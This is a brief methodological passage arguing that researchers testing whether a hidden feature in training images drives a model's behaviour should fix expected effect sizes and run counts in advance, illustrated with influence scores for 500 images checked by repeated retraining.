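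An investigator who makes no predictions in advance can explain away every failed test of a hidden feature. If people see no connection, the investigator can say that the feature is imperceptible; if retraining has no effect, that the effect is too small to measure; and if changing the suspected pattern makes no difference, that the real feature is a different one. Any of these explanations may be right in a particular case, so the investigator has to decide beforehand how large an effect to expect and how many runs are needed to detect it.

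For example, suppose the scores for 500 strange images predict that removing them will raise the target's loss by 0.2. If repeated retraining without them changes the loss by 0.00 ± 0.03, and also removing similar images makes no difference, then the scores were wrong about this group, and there is no influence for a hidden feature to explain.
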